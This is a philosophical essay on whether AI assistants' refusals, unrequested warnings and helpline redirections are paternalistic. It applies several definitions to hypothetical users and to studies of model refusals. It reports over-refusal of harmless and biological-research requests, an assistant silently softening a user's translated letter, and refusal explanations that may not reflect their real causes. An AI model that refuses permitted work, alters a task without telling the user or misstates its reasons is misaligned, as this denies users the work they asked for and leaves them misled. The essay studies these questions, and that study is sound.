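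The assistant runs on a language model, a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. The developer is the company that trained the model and wrote its rules. The gym is the deployer, the business that offers the model to its customers and can add its own instructions. A legislature may also have required a safeguard. A could therefore be the model, the developer, the gym or the state. Nearly every definition of paternalism requires A to have some belief, aim or feeling, so we need to know which of the four has it.

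### What the model would need

Dworkin's definition requires someone who believes that refusing will do Ines good. Quong's also requires that person to have a low opinion of her abilities, and Shiffrin's requires someone with a high opinion of their own abilities. Gert and Culver's definition even requires A to have a belief about what Ines believes about herself.

Whether a model can meet these conditions depends partly on what a belief is. On an undemanding view, believing that long fasts are dangerous means being reliably disposed to say so and to act accordingly. A model might have that disposition without being conscious, and might hold a low opinion of Ines's willpower in the same sense. Fox's account is harder to satisfy because it requires A to care about Ines for her own sake, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that if nothing mattered to them. Fortune (2026) reports that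 Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, acknowledges uncertainty about whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

The app told Ines that long fasts can be dangerous, but this may not be why it refused, because training shapes a model's explanations as well as its refusals. If the people who rated trial answers preferred refusals that mentioned the user's health to curt ones, the model could learn to mention health whenever it refused, whatever had caused the refusal.

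OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. For instance, a model might have learned to refuse any message that resembles one from somebody with an eating disorder, and Ines may have happened to mention calories.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't always show why they refused. Anthropic itself has warned that reasoning models "don't always say what they think", according to a Lawfare article about its rules for Claude. Ines might not see the reasoning anyway. An earlier edition of OpenAI's rules, reproduced on the Chinese programmers' site CSDN, says that OpenAI hides some models' reasoning from users, partly because it may contain material that breaks the rules and partly to protect the company from competitors.

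People also misdescribe their own motives, so we check what they say against how they behave at other times. We can check a model more thoroughly than we can check a trainer. A researcher could send Ines's request a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. In one version a doctor will supervise the fast, and in another the plan is for a character in a novel. If the assistant refused only when a real person was going to fast without supervision, the refusal would seem to depend on that person's safety, or on something that usually goes with it. This is like asking whether the landlady would still refuse Des if his liver were sound, except that a researcher could actually run this test.

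The result would still not show that the model has the kind of reason Quong's definition requires. A system's response can depend on something without the system having an opinion about it, as a smoke alarm's response depends on smoke.

### What the developers have published

The developers' staff have written down some of their reasons. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI lists three goals behind the document: to offer models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm "to users or others", and to keep the company's "license to operate". The copy on CSDN describes the last goal as protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

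A rule against planning long fasts could therefore have several purposes. It might protect Ines, protect a younger sister she passes the plan to, or keep OpenAI out of court. Only the first is the kind of reason Dworkin and Quong require. OpenAI's phrase "users or others" combines the first two, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes to a particular rule. If the people who wrote the rule did so for all three reasons, the rule isn't paternalistic on a strict reading of Dworkin's "only because", though it can be on Bullock's definition.

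OpenAI's worked examples don't always separate the reasons for a response. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the examples in the 29 October 2026 edition, more than one reason is enough to settle the answer. In one, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and an old confirmation email mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether to add a note to the order. Ordering without asking could endanger the user, while adding the note unasked would tell a restaurant something private. Both considerations favour asking, so the example can't show which would take priority if they conflicted.

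In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. The edition on CSDN places as many instructions as possible at the level that users can override most easily, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". OpenAI also does not want its models to lecture. If somebody asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, a model breaks the rules if it first raises the ethics of selling tobacco.

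OpenAI organised the October 2026 edition of the document around five values, one of which is human agency. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would decide as a decision he has already made.

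This is close to Shiffrin's definition, but it doesn't quite describe what happened to Ines. The app openly declined to give her what she asked for, rather than privately guessing what she really wanted.

Groll's account fits OpenAI's ranking of instructions better. A hard rule applies whatever the user says, whereas a default gives way when the user asks for something else, and nobody first weighs whether the change would be good for her. In Groll's terms, the user's will is structurally decisive over the defaults but not over the hard rules. We can learn this from the document without knowing what happens inside the model. (A hard rule still isn't paternalistic on his definition unless the people who made it were trying to do the user good.)

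The reason for a refusal may even be the user's own. The new edition gives the example of a user who has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he says yes. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model shouldn't ask at all if he orders cupcakes for his child's class. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more tightly than this. If they could, a model that refused the cake would be following the user's earlier instruction, as Odysseus's crew did when they kept him tied to the mast.

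Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more weight on character. Anthropic wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", like a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. Anthropic also sets some fixed limits, such as never giving meaningful help with bioweapons attacks, and expects Claude to follow more specific guidelines.

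Whose reasons count depends partly on whether a refusal comes from a rule or from the model's character. If OpenAI's staff had written a rule against planning long fasts, they would have decided Ines's case in advance, and we could ask them why. If Anthropic trained a model to be caring and thoughtful and it then turned Ines down, perhaps nobody at Anthropic had any opinion about fasting. When a gym hires a trainer for his good sense and he refuses to plan a fast, we look to his reasons, not the manager's. But if the model has no reasons, nobody may have made the judgment that Quong's definition requires.

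Even a clear rule is imperfect evidence of why a model refused a particular request. OpenAI intended the February 2025 edition of its model guidelines to cover every reason its models should refuse a request, but that doesn't show that a model followed them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition.

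*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of models from several developers on 300,000 scenarios. More than 70,000 of these produced substantially different behaviour across most of the models. Among the scenarios that divided the models most, cases in which all five OpenAI models tested frequently broke OpenAI's own rules were 5 to 13 times as common as usual. Some of those rules conflicted directly with one another. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should also report how closely their models follow the published rules. Such reports would make a rule better evidence of why an app refused.

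### The gym and the state

Perhaps OpenAI has no rule about fasting and the gym added one. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what remains. The edition on CSDN gives these businesses broad latitude, on the theory that those that restrict their customers too much will lose out to competitors. It also notes that users may not know about a business's instructions.

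If the gym's manager told the assistant not to discuss fasting, her reasons are the ones to examine. She may think that members who ask about fasts can no longer think sensibly about their weight, which would satisfy Quong's second condition. Or she may want the app to cover only exercise. OpenAI supplied a model that follows her instruction, and nobody there needs to have a view of Ines or her fast.

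If a law required health apps to send anyone who asks about a long fast to a doctor, the manager might only be obeying it. The legislators' reasons would then matter more than hers, as they did when the safety statute applied to the owner of the riding school.

Asking who could have changed the answer helps identify whose reasons count. If the manager could have got Ines her plan by deleting one line of instructions, the refusal came from the manager. If only OpenAI could have changed the answer, we should look at OpenAI's reasons, and if neither could lawfully change it, at the legislature's. Sometimes two of them will have forbidden the plan independently. The refusal could then be paternalistic on the manager's part but not on OpenAI's, if she forbade the plan to protect her members and OpenAI forbade it to protect its reputation.

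### Rules made for strangers

OpenAI writes rules for hundreds of millions of people without knowing who Ines is, and it admits that a model rarely has full information about a user's situation. So even if OpenAI restricts users for their own good, it is doubtful that the company makes the negative judgment about Ines in particular that Quong's second condition seems to require.

*Paternalism at a Distance* raises a similar question about states. Quong compares a friend who offers you $50 to visit a natural park, so that you learn to appreciate it, with a state that subsidises everyone's visits for the same reason. He thinks the friend's offer is easier to justify because she knows you, whereas the state treats all its citizens as if they couldn't learn to value nature without being paid.

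The paper argues that paternalism is worse when it singles someone out. Suppose a stranger posts free park tickets through random letterboxes because she thinks people in general don't appreciate nature. You would probably think her eccentric. It would be much more objectionable if she enclosed a letter showing that she knew you and had chosen you because she thought you didn't appreciate nature. A general law is like the random tickets. It rests on a low opinion of some part of the population, but the legislators don't know who belongs to that part or how many there are.

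If this is right, the legislators make no negative judgment about any particular citizen. Yet the paper still calls such laws paternalistic and accepts Quong's view that paternalism involves a negative judgment about B. One way to make these claims consistent is to treat B as the whole population, but a population has no willpower to doubt apart from that of its members.

It seems better to say that A acts paternalistically towards whichever members the judgment is meant for. If an online casino caps everybody's losses because some gamblers can't stop, it is protecting those gamblers, and Quong's condition can be met for them even if nobody knows who they are.

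On this reading, a general rule against planning fasts isn't paternalistic towards Ines if she is sensible about food. The people who made the rule had a low opinion of some users, but not of users like her, and they didn't expect the rule to benefit her. She loses her plan so that other users will be safer, which puts her in much the same position as the cigarette maker in Dworkin's example of impure paternalism. She might not accept this as an answer to the complaint that the app treated her like a child.

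The paper also distinguishes two ways A can feel superior to B. A may think it is better than B at deciding what is good for B, or that it runs its own life better than B runs hers. The paper argues that a state, as an abstract body, can make only the first comparison, because it does not have to resist sugary drinks itself. The same seems true of a company, and Shiffrin's definition requires only the first comparison. The staff who write the company's rules do have their own diets, and may or may not think they manage them better than users do.

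A rule that applies only to certain people comes closer to a judgment about the individual user. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces special principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the ground that teenagers' developmental needs differ from adults'. This is still a judgment about an age group. But the gym's app could refuse to plan fasts only for users whose messages suggest an eating disorder. Somebody would then have decided that people who write such messages can't be trusted with a fast, and if Ines's message met the test, the software would have classified her as one of them.

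The casino could similarly lock out only those customers who have been betting for ten hours. The managers who set the limit have a low opinion of people who bet for that long, and that opinion covers any customer the software locks out. Quong's second condition can therefore be met even if the software has no beliefs, because the software only determines whom the managers' opinion applies to.

### What we can classify without knowing whether the model has motives

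When a person's rule determines the model's answer, we can classify the refusal by that person's reasons and treat the model as the means of carrying out the rule. For example, if the gym's manager forbade fasting plans only to avoid lawsuits, the refusal fails the own-good condition, whatever the model is like.

Grill's pairs of acts and reasons are more useful here, because we can apply them without deciding whose reason produced the refusal. Refusing for Ines's own good is paternalistic if it interferes with her, whether that reason motivated someone at OpenAI or only appeared in the app's reply.

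Cornell's account doesn't require a motive either, because it depends on what a reasonable person would take the refusal to imply. A bare suggestion that Ines see a doctor may imply only that a doctor could check her blood pressure. If the reply added that people who want to fast are rarely honest with themselves about why, most readers would take it to imply that somebody knew better than Ines what was good for her. They might well blame the gym, because its name is on the app.

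These methods don't cover every refusal on the other definitions. Suppose no law, instruction or rule mentions fasting, and the developer trained the model only to be thoughtful and kind. The refusal is then paternalistic on Quong's account only if the model itself has a low opinion of Ines, and on Fox's only if it cares about her. If it can do neither, nobody has treated her paternalistically on either account, even if her mother would have given the same reply word for word.

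## Which refusals, warnings and redirections by AI assistants count

The refusal to plan Ines's fast was hard to classify because several people's reasons might have been behind it. To avoid that difficulty when comparing the definitions, suppose that Farida, who works for a developer, writes the rules for how its assistant responds, so the reasons in the table are hers. Each user is a competent adult who could get what he wants elsewhere. Farida wishes her users well in the way a donor to famine relief wishes strangers well, and the last column assumes that this kind of goodwill is enough for Fox's definition.

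| Response | Farida's reason | Interference | Substitution | Judgmental | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing instructions for making a weapon | The user might hurt other people | No | No | No | No |
| Refusing to say how much of a drug is dangerous | The user would talk himself into taking more | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing to write an essay | The student ought to learn to write, and won't unless pushed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
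| Refusing medical advice | The company might be sued | No | No | No | No |
| Refusing to write a story | The story is degrading, though it harms nobody | No | Only if she means to keep him from having such a story | No | No |
| Answering, but adding a warning he didn't ask for | He knows the danger but won't take it seriously | No | No | Yes | No |
| Giving a helpline number in place of the answer | He is too upset to cope with the answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
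| Silently doing a task differently | The result will be better for him | Yes | Yes | Only if she also doubts his reasoning, willpower or control of emotion | Yes |

On the interference account, only the silent change is paternalistic. Farida isn't acting for the user's good when she refuses the weapon instructions, the medical advice or the story. In the other refusals she withholds something that nobody owed him and that he can find elsewhere, as Marta did when she refused to build the shelves.

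The warning counts as paternalistic only on Quong's account. This is slightly awkward, since the user gets everything he asked for plus a sentence he can skip, but Quong could say that the paternalism is very trivial. If the user had asked for no warnings and the assistant added one anyway, Shiffrin would also call it paternalistic, like the surgeon's unwanted list of rare complications.

Whether refusing to write the story is paternalistic depends on what Farida is trying to do. She may only be unwilling to have her company's product write it, like the woman who won't buy cigarettes for a smoker. But if she would also want to stop the user from typing the story himself in the company's word processor, she is overruling him about what he may write, and Shiffrin can call that paternalistic.

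### A dangerous dose, an essay and a letter

Tomasz is forty and is going to a festival, where he plans to take a drug he has taken before. He asks an AI assistant how much would be dangerous for a man of his weight, and it declines to tell him. Farida wrote the rule behind this refusal because she expects people who know the dangerous dose to take almost that much. Quong would call the refusal paternalistic because Farida is trying to protect Tomasz and doubts his self-control. Shiffrin would agree, because what Tomasz puts in his body is his to decide and Farida thinks she is the better judge of whether the facts will do him good. An interference account gives little reason to call the refusal paternalistic, since a drugs charity publishes the same facts and Tomasz can quickly look them up.

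Suppose instead that Farida is worried about the teenagers who pass such figures round. She is then protecting somebody other than Tomasz, and her refusal isn't paternalistic towards him on any of the four accounts. (If she were protecting adults who had freely decided to take the drug, she would be treating *them* paternalistically, much as a state does when it restrains cigarette makers to protect smokers.)

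Or suppose Farida trusts Tomasz completely but doesn't trust the assistant, which sometimes gets figures wrong. She is still acting for his good, but she doesn't think poorly of his reasoning, self-control or ability to cope, so Quong's definition no longer counts her act as paternalistic. Shiffrin's probably doesn't either, because Farida hasn't decided anything about drugs on his behalf, just as a shop that withdraws a faulty ladder hasn't decided how a customer should climb. Fox's verdict is harder to predict, because although Farida acts out of care, it's unclear whether she has interfered in his decision or only declined to supply a bad tool for making it. She could also have let the assistant give the figure with a note that it may be wrong. If she ruled this out because she thought Tomasz would ignore the note, Quong's definition counts her act as paternalistic again.

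In another version of the case, Farida has her original reason, but Tomasz is in a country that blocks the charity's website and nobody he knows can help. The substitution, judgmental and concern verdicts are the same as in the original case, because Farida's aim and her opinion of Tomasz haven't changed. The interference verdict may change, as it might for the boatman who owned the only boat, because the refusal now leaves Tomasz with no way to find out. It changes most clearly if a drug clinic gave him the assistant and told him to ask it about doses, because he then has a good claim to an answer.

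Users who meet a refusal can often go to another assistant. In May 2026, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about biological research (*RefusalBench*, 2026). One model refused 0.1% of the time and another 94.6%. On an interference account, this much variety makes a refusal by any one assistant look fairly harmless, at least for people who know about the others and can afford them.

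The availability of other assistants matters less in the essay case. Lena, a twenty-year-old student, asks for an essay on the causes of the First World War. The assistant offers to discuss her outline but won't write the essay, for the reason in the table. Nobody owes her an essay, and she could write it herself even if this were the only assistant, whereas Tomasz can't work out a dangerous dose by thinking about it.

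The verdicts on Lena's essay depend on the reason for refusing. If Farida refuses because handing it in would be unfair to the other students, the three definitions that counted the refusal as paternalistic no longer do. Lena's university might instead have supplied the assistant and asked for the rule because it thinks students won't practise unless they have to. By enrolling, Lena has arguably agreed to let the university decide how it teaches her, so on Dworkin's definition she has consented, and on Shiffrin's the decision is no longer entirely hers. Quong's definition has no consent condition, so the university may still count as paternalistic under it.

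Bruno, who has just moved to Vienna, writes his landlord an angry letter about his broken boiler and asks the assistant to translate it into German, which he can't read. The assistant makes the letter courteous and leaves out his threat to withhold the rent, without telling him. It is following a rule that Farida wrote because she thinks tenants get further by being polite.

This is paternalistic on the interference account because Bruno has a false belief about what he is sending, and Dworkin counts misleading people as interference. On Quong's account, the verdict again depends on what Farida thinks of the user. If she thinks Bruno has lost his temper, she has a low opinion of how he manages his emotions, and she is acting paternalistically. If she thinks only that a newcomer can't know how Viennese landlords respond to threats, she thinks he lacks information, and she isn't acting paternalistically,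 even though she has changed his letter without telling him. If she wrote the rule because the company had received complaints about abusive letters, it isn't paternalistic on any of the four accounts, although Bruno still doesn't know what he has sent.

Softening the letter still counts as interference even though Bruno could have used another translation program, because he doesn't know that anything is missing and so has no reason to look for one. If the assistant had told him that it had softened the letter and offered a literal version, he could have chosen between them, and only Quong might still object.

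*Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* raises the related worry that people, who normally push back when somebody restricts them, can't do so if they haven't noticed the restriction. The paper describes an online experiment in which 137 people shopped for a T-shirt while a budgeting app influenced them to varying degrees.

People can also object to an assistant's action without thinking it reduces their autonomy. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study with 305 people and 23 everyday scenarios, in which assistants took different amounts of initiative. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, though they didn't always see such actions as reducing their autonomy.

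If they were objecting to paternalism, this is some evidence against definitions that require a loss of liberty or autonomy, and it fits Shiffrin's view that taking over someone's task can be enough for paternalism. But they may have objected for a more ordinary reason, such as expecting the assistant to make mistakes. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would have to ask again, stipulating that the assistant does the task perfectly.

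### How many refusals are for the user's good?

Researchers have counted a great many refusals, but mostly without recording whom each refusal was supposed to protect.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how language models answer requests for help getting round a rule. They used a language model to write 1,290 such requests. In a control group, the rule was just and fairly applied. In the other requests, the rule didn't deserve obedience because the authority behind it was illegitimate, the rule itself was absurd or unfair, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to be an exception. One user, for example, was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families and used another model to classify the answers.

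The models declined to help with 14,650 of the 19,430 requests about bad rules, or 75.4%. Some of these requests called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models also declined 59.6% of the requests that didn't call for such knowledge.

The classifying model recorded whether each of these refusals cited some harm apart from breaking the rule, such as physical danger from disabling a safety device or legal trouble for the user. About 70% did, which gives a rough upper limit on how many were for the user's good. The rest cited no such harm, so on their face they look more like deference to authority than paternalism.

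Probably well below 70% of the refusals cited the user's own good. The 70% figure also counts refusals that cited danger to the neighbours, and human reviewers found such harms less often than the classifying model did. In the sample they checked, the reviewers agreed every time the model found no such harm. Even a refusal that mentions the user's legal risk isn't paternalistic on Quong's account unless it involves doubt that the user can weigh that risk sensibly. In more than half of the refusals, the assistant had discussed whether the rule should be obeyed. A reply that accepts the user's criticism of the rule but still declines to help hardly implies that the user has reasoned badly.

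The wording of refusals also provides limited information. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 results. The models did not do what the user asked 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% said the model was unable to comply.

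The ethical category covers harm to anybody, illegality and impropriety. It could include a refusal meant to protect Tomasz from an overdose, one meant to protect strangers from a weapon, and a refusal to write a degrading story, although each has a different set of verdicts in the table. For our purposes, it would be more useful to divide the category by who would suffer the harm.

Li and colleagues show that one reply can do two things. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged him to see a mental health professional if he was having thoughts of harming others. The refusal protects other people. The suggestion may be meant to protect them too, but it may also be meant to help the user, and it rests on a guess about his state of mind. Li and colleagues worry that such expressions of concern treat a bad intention as a sign of illness.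 On Quong's account, the suggestion could be paternalistic even though the refusal isn't, which is a good reason to judge the parts of a reply separately.

They also found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 but in only 0–4% by early 2026. Users may find the newer refusals rude, but leaving out an apology doesn't make a refusal paternalistic. Farida has the same reason for withholding the weapon instructions whether or not the assistant apologises.

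Many complaints about cautious assistants concern *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Weidener and colleagues built a test from groups of three prompts, each group setting the same protein-design task for one harmless human protein and two riskier targets. When Anthropic's models refused outright, 99.8% of the refusals were classified as safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests the models were giving a few stock replies rather than reasoning about each request.

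Newer models still refuse harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports counts from August for models asked to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 harmless stand-ins and Claude Opus 4.8 with 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A biologist who meets one of these refusals has good reason to complain that she has been treated as a threat, but that is a different complaint from paternalism.

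### Asking to be held to a plan, or asking the assistant to decide

At eight in the evening, Gwen tells the assistant not to help her write to her ex-husband until morning. At midnight she asks for help with a message to him, and the assistant declines and reminds her of what she said. Gwen is in much the same position as the student who asked her flatmate to lock up her phone. She consented, so the refusal isn't paternalistic on an interference account. Shiffrin and Quong can both treat it as part of her own plan for managing a weakness.

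But suppose her ex-husband's mother has died that evening, and Gwen wants to send him her condolences. If the assistant refuses because Farida's rule tells it to apply such instructions literally, it is still following Gwen's instruction, though perhaps too rigidly. If Farida's rule is to refuse because late messages to former husbands do people no good, whatever users meant their instructions to rule out, then Gwen's consent doesn't cover the refusal.

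People often hand over only part of a task. In *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), 272 participants considered 23 everyday scenarios and most often chose to delegate partially. So we can't infer from a request for help that the person consents to everything the assistant does in giving it. Bruno kept the decision about what to threaten when he let the assistant choose the German words.

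Other users want the assistant to decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify which of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 could give users false beliefs, replace their values with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Severe cases of each kind occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases.

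Some users repeatedly asked what they should say to a partner, and seem to have sent the assistant's words unchanged. In one group of about fifty cases, people who had sent such messages often regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harmful in itself, because they think a person can defer to somebody without losing control of their own life.

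An assistant that writes the message a user asked for isn't acting paternalistically on any of the four accounts. Her later regret doesn't change this, because she did ask. We also can't assume that people dislike handing over such decisions. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, they approved of potentially harmful conversations more often than average, but less often than average when they later showed signs of having acted against their values.

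In a further test with invented prompts, Sharma and colleagues describe what the assistant could do instead of simply giving a value judgment when a user asks for one. It could refuse, direct the user back to her own values, or ask for her consent. Some of these replies are much more paternalistic than others.

Suppose Hanna has wondered for a year whether to leave her partner. She explains the situation and asks for a straight answer. The assistant instead asks what matters to her in a relationship, because Farida thinks people ought to work such things out for themselves and won't if a machine does it for them. This case is like that of Marta and the shelves. How to make up her mind is Hanna's business, and she has decided to get an outside opinion, so Shiffrin and Quong would both call the reply paternalistic. They wouldn't if Farida's reason were that the assistant has heard only one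 side and doesn't know enough to judge. If the assistant only asks whether Hanna would like an opinion or help thinking it through, it leaves the choice to her.

So a developer can't avoid paternalism merely by having its assistant never decide anything for anyone. Declining to decide may still be the right policy, since many people might otherwise send messages they regret.

### Users in crisis and users who may be children

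Farida's users have all been competent adults so far, but many real users are in serious trouble, and an assistant often can't tell which ones. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. They calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 like this. They argue that for someone in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment, and that trying to preserve the person's independence could do harm if it delayed help.

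In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care. One argued that deferring to a professional is safest because nobody knows how a distressed user will take the assistant's response. Another said that an AI can't discern a person's mood the way someone in the room can.

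Like Farida's reasons for distrusting the assistant's figures, these reasons concern what the assistant can't do, so someone who gives a helpline number because of them needn't have a low opinion of the user. One user suggested that assistants should explain themselves similarly, by saying that they make mistakes and don't want to hurt anyone with them.

Someone can also support the helpline because he doubts the user's present state of mind. A person who is planning to kill himself tonight may be like the man at Mill's bridge who is too excited or absorbed to think properly. One professional said clinicians check by asking whether the person has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means, and become more concerned with each yes. A soft paternalist would do much the same, so definitions that exclude soft paternalism would exclude supporting the helpline for this reason.

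On Quong's account it is paternalistic, because it rests on a judgment that he can't manage his emotions right now. I don't think this should trouble anyone who supports the helpline, since Quong says only that such acts are *presumptively* wrong, and the risk that someone will die tonight is a very good reason to interrupt him.

Some users are grateful afterwards. One man in the interviews had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later said that it had done the right thing and that he wished he had listened sooner. He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. In the survey, participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects, which suggests that participants expected some of the distress to pass. The long-term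 rating is only about neutral, but Tang and colleagues took the examples mainly from news stories and online posts, which tend to describe bad experiences.

Children give a developer a different reason for caution. If a fourteen-year-old asks about a drug dose, hardly anybody will mind if the assistant refuses to answer. Quong can call the refusal justified paternalism, whereas Shiffrin would deny that it is paternalism at all if she counts a fourteen-year-old as a child. It is harder to classify the same refusal when an adult gets it because he might be fourteen. A barman who asks a thirty-year-old woman for proof of age isn't doubting her judgment. He just doesn't know how old she is. Farida isn't doubting the adult user's judgment either, but the barman will serve the woman once she shows her card. If the assistant can't check ages, the adult goes without an answer for the sake of children.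 That may be unfair to him, but the refusal isn't based on a belief that he can't run his own life.

Developers can also make protective replies kinder. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) drew on crisis counselling and similar practices to write instructions for refusing dangerous requests. The model had to acknowledge the person, refuse gently, suggest a small step the person could take, name suitable services as real options, and end on a hopeful note. On 500 test prompts, the instructions raised the model's average score from 71.85 to 92.03 out of 100. Another language model scored the replies on four criteria, one of which was whether they referred the user to outside help, as the instructions required. The scores therefore measure whether the model followed instructions more than whether anyone would feel better. When Barmina and colleagues instead trained a model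 on such replies, it almost always referred people elsewhere, but its replies became less relevant to what people had written.

One user described a similar case to Tang and colleagues. While chatting with an assistant about getting older, he mentioned that one drink now makes him tired, though he used to manage a couple. The assistant replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor. If the developer's only reason for this reply was fear of lawsuits, it wasn't paternalistic on any of the four accounts, despite how it made him feel. It could still be paternalistic on Cornell's account, depending on what a reasonable person would take it to imply.

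Other users complained that the advice ignored what they knew about their own lives. One woman avoids the American crisis line because a call can bring the police to her door. She is disabled, and was upset by refusals that came with a suggestion to take a walk outside. Whether such advice would help her is partly a factual question, and she knows most of the relevant facts. Farida could accept this without thinking any worse of the helpline for other people.

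Badly judged attempts to protect users may also fail. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a study of how language models respond to vulnerable users, warns that very restrictive responses lead people to leave or find workarounds. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. A refusal's tone can make things worse. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals in the suicide and self-harm category presented the request as wrong, though people making such requests may already feel deeply ashamed. These problems don't make the refusals less paternalistic, because someone can harm a user while trying to help him.

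A developer may have little choice about some referrals. Tang and colleagues note that a California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. But the company can often decide what else the assistant does. One therapist suggested that the assistant ask the user which of two crisis services he would rather contact, because this reminds him that he can still choose. Several users wanted the assistant to ask what they meant before refusing. If it had asked the man who gets tired after one drink, it would probably have found out that he wasn't looking for medical advice.
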